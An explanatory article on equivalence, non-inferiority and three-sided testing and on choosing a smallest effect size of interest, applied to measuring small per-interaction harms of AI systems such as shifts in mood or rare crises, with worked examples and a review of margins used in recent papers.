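# Setting a smallest effect size of interest for per-interaction harms of AI systems

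## Why finding no effect does not show that there is none

The smallest effect size of interest is the smallest effect that would matter for the decision. Researchers need it to show that a drug, product or exposure does no harm worth acting on, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Medicine has used such thresholds for decades, and psychology has adopted them more recently. With AI systems, the need for a threshold tends to come up after a study looks for a harm, such as loneliness or a drift in political beliefs, and finds no clear difference between people who used the system and people who did not. How reassuring that result is depends on how large a harm the study could have missed and how large a harm would matter. An interaction here means one person having one conversation with an AI system or using it once.

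### The basic terms

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to groups, called arms. People in one arm use the AI system, and people in the other use something else or nothing. The researchers then measure an outcome in both arms, such as a score on a mood questionnaire. The effect size is how much that outcome differs between people exposed to the system and people who are not. It can be a difference in averages or in the probability of some event.

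A five-point difference in average mood scores means little to someone who does not know the scale, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome varies between people. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, and an effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

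Two groups of people will differ a little even if the system has no effect on them, because they are different people. The p-value measures how well the data fit that explanation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of getting data at least as far from a statistical model's predictions as the observed data are, if every assumption in the model were correct. One of those assumptions is usually that the effect is zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Because the calculation starts by assuming no effect, it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.40 therefore does not mean a 40% chance that there is no effect, though people often read it that way.

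Researchers can run the same test on any other effect size. The 95% confidence interval contains the sizes with p-values above 0.05, which are roughly the effects that remain compatible with the data. If all the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true effect, though any single interval either contains it or does not. For a harm, the top of the interval is the number to look at, and "upper bound" refers to the top of the two-sided 95% interval unless another level is stated.

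Statistical power, calculated before a study begins, is the probability that the study will give a significant result if the true effect is a given size. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls as the outcome becomes more variable.

### A trial that finds exactly zero

Suppose 400 people take part in a trial of a chatbot, 200 per arm, and the average mood score at the end is identical in the two arms. The observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1, its maximum, so the trial appears to show no effect.

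The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 SD. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so this one runs from about −0.20 to +0.20 SD. The trial cannot exclude a true harm of 0.19 SD, because that value lies inside the interval. If the chatbot worsened mood by 0.19 SD, the chance of a significant result in a trial of this size, called its power, would be about 48%. For a true harm of 0.1 SD, it would be about 17%.

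In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it found no significant difference, since it had usually produced only an absence of evidence of a difference. One of their examples is a trial that compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, an injection procedure, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real, about the same chance as if the treatments were identical. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

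Running more such studies does not help if people only count how many found a significant effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five had found a significant effect on deaths. Pooling the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the benefit because most of the individual trials had looked like failures. People can miss a harm in the same way. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

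Researchers still have to repeat these old warnings. Most recently, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result can be non-significant either because no meaningful difference exists or because the study had too few subjects, or too much variation between them, to reliably detect a difference that does exist. The p-value alone does not show which explanation is correct.

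This mistake is common in psychology. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as a sign that the effect is absent, and that only 4% to 8% openly discuss the possibility that the study missed a real effect. The first estimate may be somewhat high, because the coders counted softer wording such as "the groups were similar" as an error and, where an article contained several relevant statements, used the most revealing one. When only articles that claimed no effect in the population at large are counted, the range is 54% to 62%. The problem extends to economics. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) found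 that over 72% of the null claims in abstracts from five top economics journals carried no qualification.

With harms, the error also affects different people. If a trial fails to show that a new drug works, the drug is usually not adopted, and patients carry on with what they had. But people usually keep using an existing product when a study fails to show that it is harmful. Altman and Bland accepted the first response and questioned the second. In 1995 they listed cases where officials and others were citing an absence of evidence, including pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of the cattle disease BSE to people.

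### When a detectable effect is too small to matter

Larger studies would narrow the interval and make missed harms less likely, but with enough data even a very small difference becomes statistically significant. A textbook chapter by Lakens, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, gives an example in which researchers make people carry heavy boxes and want to check that this has not changed their mood. Average mood differs by 0.32 points between the two groups. With 15 people per group, the p-value is 0.42, and the researchers would be tempted to report no difference. With 200 people per group and the same spread, the same 0.32-point difference has a p-value of 0.003.

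With a large enough sample, almost any comparison is statistically significant. A company with a popular chatbot could plausibly run a trial on its own users with a million people in each arm. The standard error would then be about 0.0014 SD, so a difference of 0.003 SD would be significant, even though it would move someone only from the 50th percentile to about the 50.1st. The system may not have caused even that difference. Greenland and colleagues warn that in a large study, small violations of the study's assumptions can also produce significance, and slightly different dropout in the two arms might be enough.

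Two conditions that differ in any real respect will rarely have identical effects on people. The statistician John Tukey, whom Murphy and colleagues quote, thought it foolish to ask whether the effects of A and B differ, because they always do, "for some decimal place". If so, testing whether an AI system has exactly zero effect on its users' mood is nearly pointless. A small study will fail to reject zero and a huge one will reject it, but neither result shows whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

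To conclude that an effect is negligible, researchers need to state how large an effect would matter. According to Lakens, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1954 that researchers test whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". This threshold is now called the smallest effect size of interest, and anything below it counts as negligible for the purpose at hand. Written as a number that a study must rule out, it is the margin, δ. None of the 599 articles that Murphy and colleagues examined specified one.

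Once a margin is set, the trial that found exactly zero can be interpreted. Its upper bound was about 0.20 SD. If the smallest harm that matters is 0.3 SD, the trial has ruled out a harm that large, and any harm is negligible by that standard, but if it is 0.1 SD, the question is still open. The next section covers the formal tests for making this decision. In the box-carrying example, Lakens supposes that a change of less than half a point is too small to matter. The study with 200 people per group then supports concluding both that the difference is not zero and that it is too small to matter, although the second conclusion only barely passes its test.

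The choice of margin can change the conclusion in real studies too. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis that covers AI advice to jurors, includes two non-significant effects, of 0.015 SD and −0.102 SD. The first counts as negligible if the margin is 0.15 SD, but not if it is 0.10 SD. The second counts as negligible at 0.25 SD and is inconclusive at 0.20 SD. A reader told only that both were "not significant" would have taken them for the same finding. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before they see the data, or they could pick whichever one gave the answer they wanted.

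### Two forms of harm from a single interaction

A harm from one interaction can take two forms, which need different measurements. The first is a small shift in an average, such as people being slightly more confident in a false belief, or in a slightly lower mood, after talking to a chatbot. This can happen without anyone being badly hurt, and most people would not notice it. The natural unit for measuring the shift is the standard deviation (SD).

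The other form is a small rise in the probability of a rare event, such as a mental health crisis or a violent act. Nearly every interaction passes without incident, and all the harm falls on a few people. Suppose a crisis follows one conversation in 10,000 anyway, and a chatbot doubles that to two in 10,000. In a trial with 200 people per arm and one conversation each, there is about a 94% chance that nobody in either arm has a crisis, which is the result the trial would almost certainly give if the chatbot were safe.

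Rare, severe harms need to be counted directly because an average can hide them. If a system lowered the mood of one person in 10,000 by a catastrophic 3 SD and left everyone else alone, the average would move by 0.0003 SD, which even a trial with a million people per arm would probably miss. A small shift in everyone's mood can also make extreme cases more common. On a bell curve, moving everyone 0.1 SD in the harmful direction raises the share of people beyond 3 SD from about 13.5 to 18.7 per 10,000, an increase of more than a third. A shift that looks trivial for the typical user may therefore matter for people who were already near that threshold.

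### Why the number of interactions makes the choice hard

Altman and Bland ended their note by saying that how important it is to look for a harm depends on how serious it would be and how widespread the exposure is. Exposure to AI systems is very widespread. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's products each week. That may overstate the number of people, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). But the figure covers only one company, and many people have more than one conversation a week.

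A one-in-a-million risk per interaction may be negligible to a person deciding whether to open a chatbot, but over 1.2 billion interactions it amounts to about 1,200 events. A trial with a few hundred people is far too small to detect such a risk. A margin loose enough for an affordable study to test may therefore allow a total number of events that nobody would accept, but testing a stricter one may require more data than anyone can collect.

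It is also less clear what adding up shifts in averages would mean. A thousand crises are plainly worse than one, but a billion imperceptible dips in mood could amount to a large harm or to no harm that anyone experiences. Which of these is right is partly a question of values, so we cannot answer it with statistics alone.

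## How equivalence and non-inferiority tests work

The null hypothesis of a significance test is its starting assumption, usually that there is no effect. To show that a harm is negligible, researchers instead start by assuming that the harm is at least δ. If they can reject that assumption, they can conclude that the harm is smaller than δ.

The reversal matters most when a study is too small, because a small study rarely rejects its null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is the ordinary one of no effect, people tend to find this reassuring. Under the reversed hypothesis, that the harm is at least δ, a company cannot clear its chatbot by running a weak trial. But failing to reject the reversed hypothesis does not show that the harm is that large. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, notes that when one study fails to show that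 two products are equivalent, a later study still could.

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, where the question was whether two versions of a drug, such as a generic and the original, deliver about the same amount into the blood. Too much can be as bad as too little, so the difference between the two averages has to lie between −δ and +δ. The two one-sided tests procedure, often shortened to TOST, checks each side separately:

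1. Choose the margin δ and the error rate α, usually 5%, before collecting data.
2. Measure the difference between the two averages, d, and its standard error, SE.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is +δ or more, using t = (δ − d) / SE.
4. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is −δ or less, using t = (d + δ) / SE.
5. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both values of t exceed the critical value, which is about 1.65 for a large sample when α is 5%.

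Each of these is a t-test that compares the difference with δ or −δ instead of zero. In the chatbot trial with 200 people per arm, d was exactly zero and the standard error was 0.1 SD. With a margin of 0.3 SD, both values of t are 3 and the trial passes easily. With a margin of 0.1 SD, both are 1 and it fails.

The two tests usually give different p-values. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) works through a replication of a study in which seeing organic food had made people's moral judgments harsher. In the replication, average judgments differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the equivalence margin was 0.384 points. The two tests gave t-values of 3.14 and 2.69, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. Researchers normally report only the larger p-value, because if it is small enough, the other must be too.

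Researchers usually make each test stricter when they run two, because a second test adds another chance of a false positive. Equivalence testing doesn't need this adjustment because both tests have to succeed. Suppose the true difference is exactly +δ. To conclude wrongly that the products are equivalent, researchers would have to reject +δ, which happens at most 5% of the time. Also requiring them to reject −δ cannot make the mistake more likely.

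The procedure is hard to pass when the data are imprecise. If the standard error is too large relative to δ, no result can pass, not even an observed difference of zero. Schuirmann calculated that when the margin is twice the standard error, a modest-sized study has slightly less than a 25% chance of demonstrating equivalence even if the two products are identical. The chatbot trial would be in roughly this position with a margin of 0.2 SD. It would pass because the observed difference happened to be exactly zero, but most trials of that size would not pass even if the chatbot were harmless.

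Before this procedure caught on, drug researchers commonly used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They ran an ordinary significance test, and if the result was not significant, they estimated the test's power to detect a difference of δ. If the power was at least 80%, they declared the products equivalent. People still argue in much the same way when they say that a well-powered study found no significant effect.

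Schuirmann showed that the power approach can penalize more precise data. In one of the paper's examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the power approach, the products count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the difference is then significantly different from zero. The two one-sided tests lead to the opposite, more sensible conclusion in both cases. The power approach can also lead to non-equivalent products being judged equivalent too often, in up to 6% of cases for a trial of about 12 people and close to 20% for very large trials.

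### Where the tests came from

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) traces the formal test against a fixed margin to a 1959 book by Lehmann, who had raised the basic idea with Hodges five years earlier. Westlake approached the problem through confidence intervals in 1976, and other statisticians then brought it back into Lehmann's testing framework. Schuirmann described the two one-sided tests in 1981 and compared them with the power approach in 1987. International guidelines for clinical trials adopted fixed margins around 2000.

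Psychologists took much longer to adopt the tests. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers had repeatedly tried to introduce them, but the tests became popular only during the replication crisis, when many published findings failed to hold up and psychologists needed a way to interpret the failures. One prompt was a set of experiments that seemed to show people could sense the future. Lakens thought a lack of easy-to-use software had also held the tests back, and released a spreadsheet and a software package with the 2017 paper. Political scientists and economists have since adopted the tests, but Tomek and colleagues find that the life sciences still underuse them.

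### The non-inferiority test

With most harms, only one direction is a problem. If researchers want to know whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, they do not need to rule out the possibility that it makes them much less lonely. They can drop the test against −δ and keep the one against +δ. If positive values of d mean harm, the calculation is

t = (δ − d) / SE

and the researchers conclude that the harm is smaller than δ if t is large enough. This is the non-inferiority test. The name comes from drug trials in which a new treatment may be slightly worse than an existing one, but not by more than the margin.

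The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes safety among the uses of the test. The aim is to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount compared with another treatment, a placebo or no treatment. For an AI system, the comparator might be the previous model, a search engine or no AI. The outcome can be an average or the probability of an event, but the formula becomes unreliable when a study records only a few events.

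Testing only one side also requires fewer people. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers want a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 SD when the true effect is zero. They need 88 people per group for the equivalence test and 70 for the one-sided version.

Researchers need the full equivalence test, rather than the one-sided test, if a change in either direction would count as harm. For example, many people would object to a chatbot that shifted its users' political opinions either way.

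### Reading the result from a confidence interval

Researchers can use the confidence interval instead of t-values. A result passes a non-inferiority test if the upper end of the interval is below δ, and it passes an equivalence test if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. This is the same calculation rearranged, since t exceeds 1.96 exactly when d + 1.96 × SE is less than δ.

Suppose a trial estimates that a chatbot lowers mood by 0.01 SD, with a standard error of 0.008, which would take about 31,000 people per arm. The upper bound of the 95% confidence interval is 0.01 + 1.96 × 0.008, or about 0.026 SD. The trial therefore passes with a margin of 0.03 SD but fails with a margin of 0.02 SD, even though the estimate is only half the smaller margin. Failing means only that the data have not ruled out a harm above 0.02 SD, not that such a harm is probable.

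Fields differ in which interval they use. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, and a 90% interval leaves 5%, so two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level correspond to a 90% interval. Psychologists use the 90% interval, as do regulators when they compare a generic drug with the original. Tomek and colleagues describe the regulators' standard rule, under which the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' levels in the blood must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

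For other clinical trials, the European Medicines Agency asks for a 95% interval, even when only one end of it matters. This matches its standard for showing that a drug works, which is that the 95% interval must lie entirely on the beneficial side of zero. A drug with no effect would meet that standard by chance 2.5% of the time, and a drug that is worse by exactly the margin would pass a non-inferiority test equally often.

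The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can decide a close case. In the chatbot example, the top of the 90% interval is about 0.023 SD, so with a margin of 0.025 SD the chatbot would pass at 90% and fail at 95%. There is no mathematically correct level, because the choice depends on how often it is acceptable to wrongly clear something harmful. The stricter level seems more suitable when a very large number of people will use the product.

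### Combining the test with an ordinary significance test

Researchers often want to know whether there is any harm and whether it is smaller than the margin. Lakens describes the four possible results of testing both. The table shows an example of each for a margin of 0.03 SD, using the 95% interval throughout.

| Estimated harm (SD) | Standard error | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Smaller than 0.03? | Conclusion |
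|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.008 | −0.006 to 0.026 | Not shown | Yes | Any harm is negligible |
| 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.018 | Yes | Yes | There is a harm, but it is negligible |
| 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.009 to 0.041 | Yes | Not shown | There is a harm, and it may be large enough to matter |
| 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.029 to 0.049 | Not shown | Not shown | Inconclusive |

Three of the rows have the same estimate, 0.010, and differ only in precision. The sample size ranges from about 5,000 people per arm in the inconclusive trial to 125,000 in the one that shows a negligible harm.

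A harm can be both statistically significant and negligible, as in the larger box-carrying study, because the two tests compare the estimate with different numbers. Both findings belong in the study's report. With an AI system, a headline mentioning only the significant harm would alarm people unnecessarily, while mentioning only the passed test would hide a harm that is probably real.

A pass is more reassuring when the margin is smaller, so researchers should always report the margin with the result. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out that ruling out effects beyond 0.9 SD is very different from ruling out effects beyond 0.2 SD, though a summary could describe both as the absence of a meaningful effect. It also advises against writing that there was "no effect", because the test does not rule out effects smaller than the margin.

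### Three-sided testing

In the third row of the table, the interval runs from 0.009 to 0.041, so the true harm could be on either side of 0.03. The harm is significantly different from zero and the study has failed to show that it is negligible, but these two results don't establish that it is large enough to matter.

To show that a harm matters, researchers need another test, with the null hypothesis that the harm is δ or less. They can reject it if the whole 95% interval lies above δ. For example, an estimate of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.008 has an interval from about 0.034 to 0.066 SD, so they can reject the null hypothesis if δ is below about 0.034 SD.

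In *Three‐sided hypothesis testing*, Goeman, Solari and Stijnen (2010) proposed running all of these tests together in clinical trials. The possible effects fall into three regions: below −δ, between −δ and +δ, and above +δ. Researchers either place the true effect in one region or conclude that the data are insufficient to do so.

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) illustrates this with a company testing a sales pitch in some of its branches. The company decides that a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales does not matter. The standard error is $3,000. If the pitch raises sales by $18,000, the 95% interval starts at about $12,100, so the company makes every branch use it. If it raises sales by $4,500, the 90% interval ends at about $9,400, so the effect is negligible and branches can choose for themselves. If sales fall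 by $15,500, the estimate is well beyond the margin, but the 95% interval includes losses as small as about $9,600. The company cannot yet conclude that the loss matters, so it continues the experiment.

The tests for effects beyond the margin use the 95% interval because researchers could mistakenly place a negligible effect either above +δ or below −δ, and allowing 2.5% for each error keeps the total at 5%. The equivalence test can keep its 90% interval because, if the true effect is +δ or more, any wrong conclusion requires an estimate far enough below +δ to reject +δ at the 5% level, which happens at most 5% of the time. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing as the default whenever researchers can specify a meaningful margin, since it adds a possible conclusion without making the equivalence test harder to pass.

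For AI harms, the extra test distinguishes systems that researchers have shown to be harmful from systems with inconclusive results. More data will usually resolve the inconclusive cases, but if the true harm is almost exactly δ, even a very large study may not.

### Which errors the tests control

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5% when a system has no effect, but it does not limit how often researchers miss a real harm. That rate depends on the size of the study.

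An equivalence or non-inferiority test that uses a 95% interval has at most a 2.5% chance of calling a harm negligible when it is δ or more. That chance is highest when the true harm is exactly δ and falls quickly as the harm increases. With a standard error of 0.008 and a margin of 0.03, a true harm of 0.04 would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The test does not limit how often a harmless system fails, which depends on the size of the study. This suits safety testing because the disadvantage of a small study falls on whoever wants to show that the system is safe.

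These limits cover only errors due to chance. If many people in the chatbot arm never open the chatbot, or the mood questionnaire is too crude, the two arms will look more alike than they should. This makes it harder to claim an effect in an ordinary test, but it makes the system look safer in a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency warns that doubts about such problems can make a result impossible to interpret.

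### Why the margin has to come first

The limit on errors also holds only if researchers fix the margin before they see the data. Suppose they decide that a harm of 0.02 SD would matter, and the true harm is exactly 0.02. With a standard error of 0.008, they will wrongly call it negligible 2.5% of the time. But if, whenever the trial fails, they look at the upper bound, decide that 0.03 is a more reasonable margin, and test again, they will call the harm negligible about 24% of the time, even though it is as large as their original margin.

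Researchers who are willing to move the margin far enough will always pass the test, because every finite upper bound is below some margin. Koobs and Koning describe a similar objection by Campbell and Gustafson, who noted that a trial passes by construction when the margin is taken from its own data. The statistician Ng calculated that a repeat of the same trial would pass that margin only half the time.

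Critics of a system can also misuse a margin that can be changed after the results are known. After seeing that the upper bound for the chatbot in the earlier example is 0.026 SD, someone who wants it to fail could argue that the margin should have been 0.025 SD.

The upper bound remains valid if the margin changes. Koobs and Koning argue that researchers should report this bound without a pass-or-fail verdict, an alternative discussed in a later section. But if a study reports a pass or fail, its plan has to specify the margin. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing the margin afterward, because it is hard to convince anyone that the results did not influence the choice. Schuirmann thought that experts in medicine and drug science should choose the margin, not the statistician.

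## How researchers choose the smallest effect that matters

Schuirmann wanted experts to choose the margin, but they still need a reason for picking one number over another. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, advises researchers to justify the threshold on practical, clinical or economic grounds before they see the data. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025) reviews studies that tested whether an effect exceeds a minimum size and finds that many lacked a proper justification for that size. In some, the researchers set it after collecting the data.

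### Conventional benchmarks

Many researchers borrow a number from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose 1988 book on statistical power called a difference of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 SD medium and 0.8 SD large. Cohen's example of a 0.2 SD difference was the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. For a correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together on a scale from −1 to 1, the benchmark for a small effect is 0.1. The two benchmarks for a small effect are nearly equivalent when a study compares two groups of equal size.

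Cohen meant the benchmarks for cases where researchers had nothing better to go on. Researchers who use 0.2 SD as a margin assume that a "small" effect is also unimportant, which depends on the outcome. They also assume that an SD represents the same amount of change in every sample, but it measures only how much the people in a sample differ from one another. In a trial of people with very similar moods, 0.2 SD is fewer points on the questionnaire than in a trial of a more varied group, so the same drop in mood could exceed the margin in the first trial but not in the second. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends setting margins in the outcome's original units, though for the more technical reason that converting from SDs slightly biases the test.

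Some psychologists suggest a separate reason to ignore correlations below 0.1. In large surveys, nearly everything correlates a little with everything else, for reasons unrelated to the theory under study. This argument makes sense for surveys, but it is a poor reason to ignore a small harm in a randomized trial, because random assignment removes most of these incidental correlations.

### Null claims in economics journals

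Even these lenient thresholds are hard to pass. Fitzgerald started with 279 claims of no effect, or a negligible one, in the abstracts of 158 articles published in five leading economics journals from 2020 to 2023. Using public data, Fitzgerald reproduced 876 estimates behind 135 of these claims, from 81 articles. Fitzgerald then ran two sets of equivalence tests on the estimates at the 5% level, one with a margin of 0.2 SD and the other with a correlation of 0.1 as the margin.

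For the average claim, 36% to 39% of the supporting estimates failed at 0.2 SD, and 61% to 63% failed at a correlation of 0.1. The ranges come from different ways of weighting claims and articles. When Fitzgerald later counted individual estimates instead, over 39% failed at 0.2 SD and over 69% failed at a correlation of 0.1.

A failure does not show that the claim was false. Half of the estimates were within 0.036 SD of zero. The failures were mainly due to imprecision, and about a third of the estimates came from analyses with less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD.

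The correlation margin is harder to pass because Fitzgerald calculates precision from the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information in an analysis. This number can be far lower than the number of people if they are clustered in schools or villages. Half of the estimates had 180 degrees of freedom or fewer. At 180, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 to either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would fail.

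Fitzgerald also surveyed 62 researchers. The median respondent would accept a failure rate of 11% to 13%, depending on the margin, but expected 35% to 38%. To get the failure rate down to 13%, researchers would have to widen the margin until they were treating a correlation of 0.317 as negligible. That is larger than nearly three quarters of published effects in economics.

Fitzgerald uses the benchmarks to assess a whole literature but advises against using them for a single research question, because two different effects will rarely have the same threshold. More than a quarter of published effects in economics are smaller than a correlation of 0.1, and researchers presumably considered at least some of them worth knowing about.

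### Typical effects and detectable effects

Researchers can tailor the benchmark to the effects typical of their own field, provided the literature measures those effects accurately. Small studies reach significance only when they happen to find a large effect, so if journals favor significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. A margin based on them will be too wide. For harms, the typical effect may also be bad in itself. If most chatbots lowered their users' mood by 0.1 SD, that would not make a drop of 0.1 SD acceptable.

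Another approach bases the margin on the sample size. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) notes that researchers using traditional tests quantify the smallest effect they care about with the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest effect that a study has a good chance of finding, usually 80%, and it equals about 2.8 standard errors. The chatbot trial with 200 people per arm has a minimum detectable effect of 0.28 SD. With 50 people per arm it would be 0.56 SD, and with 20,000 it would be 0.028 SD. The argument for this method is that nobody would design a study around effects it cannot find. But the budget often determines the sample size, and therefore the margin, so a company could make a larger harm "negligible" by recruiting fewer people.

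The method is easier to defend when researchers are repeating someone else's study. Under the "small telescopes" approach, which the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015, the margin is the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If a larger study rules out an effect of that size, the original researchers probably could not have detected what they reported. The margin is 0.40 SD for an original study with 30 people per group and 0.04 SD for one with 3,000. The harm that would matter to users doesn't depend on the original study's sample size, so this method can test an earlier claim but cannot show that a product is safe.

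### The smallest change a person notices

Some theories imply a smallest effect that matters. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study of whether women's faces become redder during the fertile phase of their cycle, as a signal to men. Measurements of 22 women showed an increase in redness, but it was too small for men to see, so it could not have worked as a signal.

For moods and symptoms, researchers can ask people whether they noticed a change. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, applied this method to a common questionnaire with 20 items, each scored from 1 to 5:

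1. People filled in the questionnaire twice, several days apart.
2. The second time, they also said whether their feelings had changed not at all, a little or a lot. This question is the anchor.
3. Among those who answered "a little", the researchers calculated the average change in score.

The average was 0.26 points for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones. A study of whether something noticeably affects mood might therefore use a margin of about 0.3 points. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients.

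This threshold has a meaning that 0.2 SD lacks, because it comes from people's own experience of the outcome. But it relies on people comparing how they feel now with their memory of how they felt several days earlier. The order of the questions might also affect the answers. Anvari's *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference* compares asking the anchor question before and after the questionnaire.

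The method also measures change within one person, while a trial measures a difference between two averages. If average mood is 0.28 points worse in the chatbot arm, everyone may feel slightly worse, or one person in ten may feel 2.8 points worse while the others are unchanged.

### Costs and outside judges

A cost-benefit analysis bases the smallest effect of interest on the effect's consequences. In one example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, people would pay about $40 to $50 to avoid a day of eye irritation. A program that costs $20 per person per year is worth running if it prevents at least half a day of irritation per person per year, so half a day is the smallest effect of interest. This justifies the threshold much better than a convention does, but it requires putting a price on the outcome, which is harder for loneliness or false beliefs than for eye irritation.

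Whatever method they use, researchers who want a particular result may choose a margin that favors it. Fitzgerald points out that fixing the margin in advance doesn't prevent this, because they can commit to a very wide one. Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts or stakeholders, "What is the smallest effect that you would consider practically meaningful?", and using the median answer. The economics study did this for its main result, comparing the failure rates with the highest rate the median respondent would accept.

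Experts seem able to set a threshold if they get some help. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for setting one, and most of them did. The study doesn't show that their thresholds are right, and memory researchers have no special authority over how much harm the public should accept. For a widely used chatbot, the stakeholders would have to include its users.

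### Margins in recent AI papers

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, mostly to compare models or ways of scoring them, and their reasons for choosing a margin vary a lot.

Several papers rely on conventions. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) to compare AI-written exam questions with real ones from the SAT, a US college admissions test. It cites Cohen and adds that a margin of 0.1 SD would require impractically large samples. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, because that is about 0.2 SD and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters.

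Other researchers base the margin on the measurement scale. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) uses an AI judge to score how closely generated text resembles copyrighted books. Its margin is ±0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half of one scoring category. This is a sensible way to decide whether two scores are distinguishable, but it does not establish how much resemblance matters legally.

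Two papers use a margin of 5 percentage points for unrelated reasons. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) calls 5 points negligible for choosing among eight models with similar scores, because a separate group of models differs from them by 30 to 48 points. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) test whether extra training fixes a model's mistakes on long puzzles. They say a rival explanation of the mistakes predicts an improvement of at least 5 points, and they found an improvement of 0.9 points. Their margin is well suited to choosing between two theories, but the rival theory's supporters never stated it, and the test used only three training runs.

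A margin can look strict because of the benchmark researchers compare it with. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tests whether a small model that adjusts sound settings is equivalent to GPT-4o mini, a commercial model. People rated the results on a five-point scale, and the margin was ±0.25 points. The paper calls this margin conservative because a common rule of thumb treats half a standard deviation (SD), or 0.44 points here, as the smallest difference that matters. But Cohen's benchmark for a small effect, 0.2 SD, would be only about 0.18 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points, so the two models count as equivalent with a margin of 0.25 but not with a margin of 0.18. A 95% interval would have ended almost exactly at 0.25.

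*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language model designs by their prediction error. Half of the pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten are equivalent with a margin of 0.03. Reporting several margins, as this paper and the translation and response-drift papers do, lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of margin.

Researchers sometimes give no reason for the smallest effect they choose. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses a margin of 10 percentage points in the probability of completing a task, and states that the archived records contain no justification based on deployment costs or statistical power. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, study ways of changing how often models propose harmful actions. They use a margin of ±7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were known.

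Researchers can sometimes choose an equivalence margin after the data are collected. In simulations from *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021), the error rate rises as the margin follows the data more closely, but the test remains valid if the margin is independent of the data. A reviewer who had not seen the results could therefore propose a margin safely.

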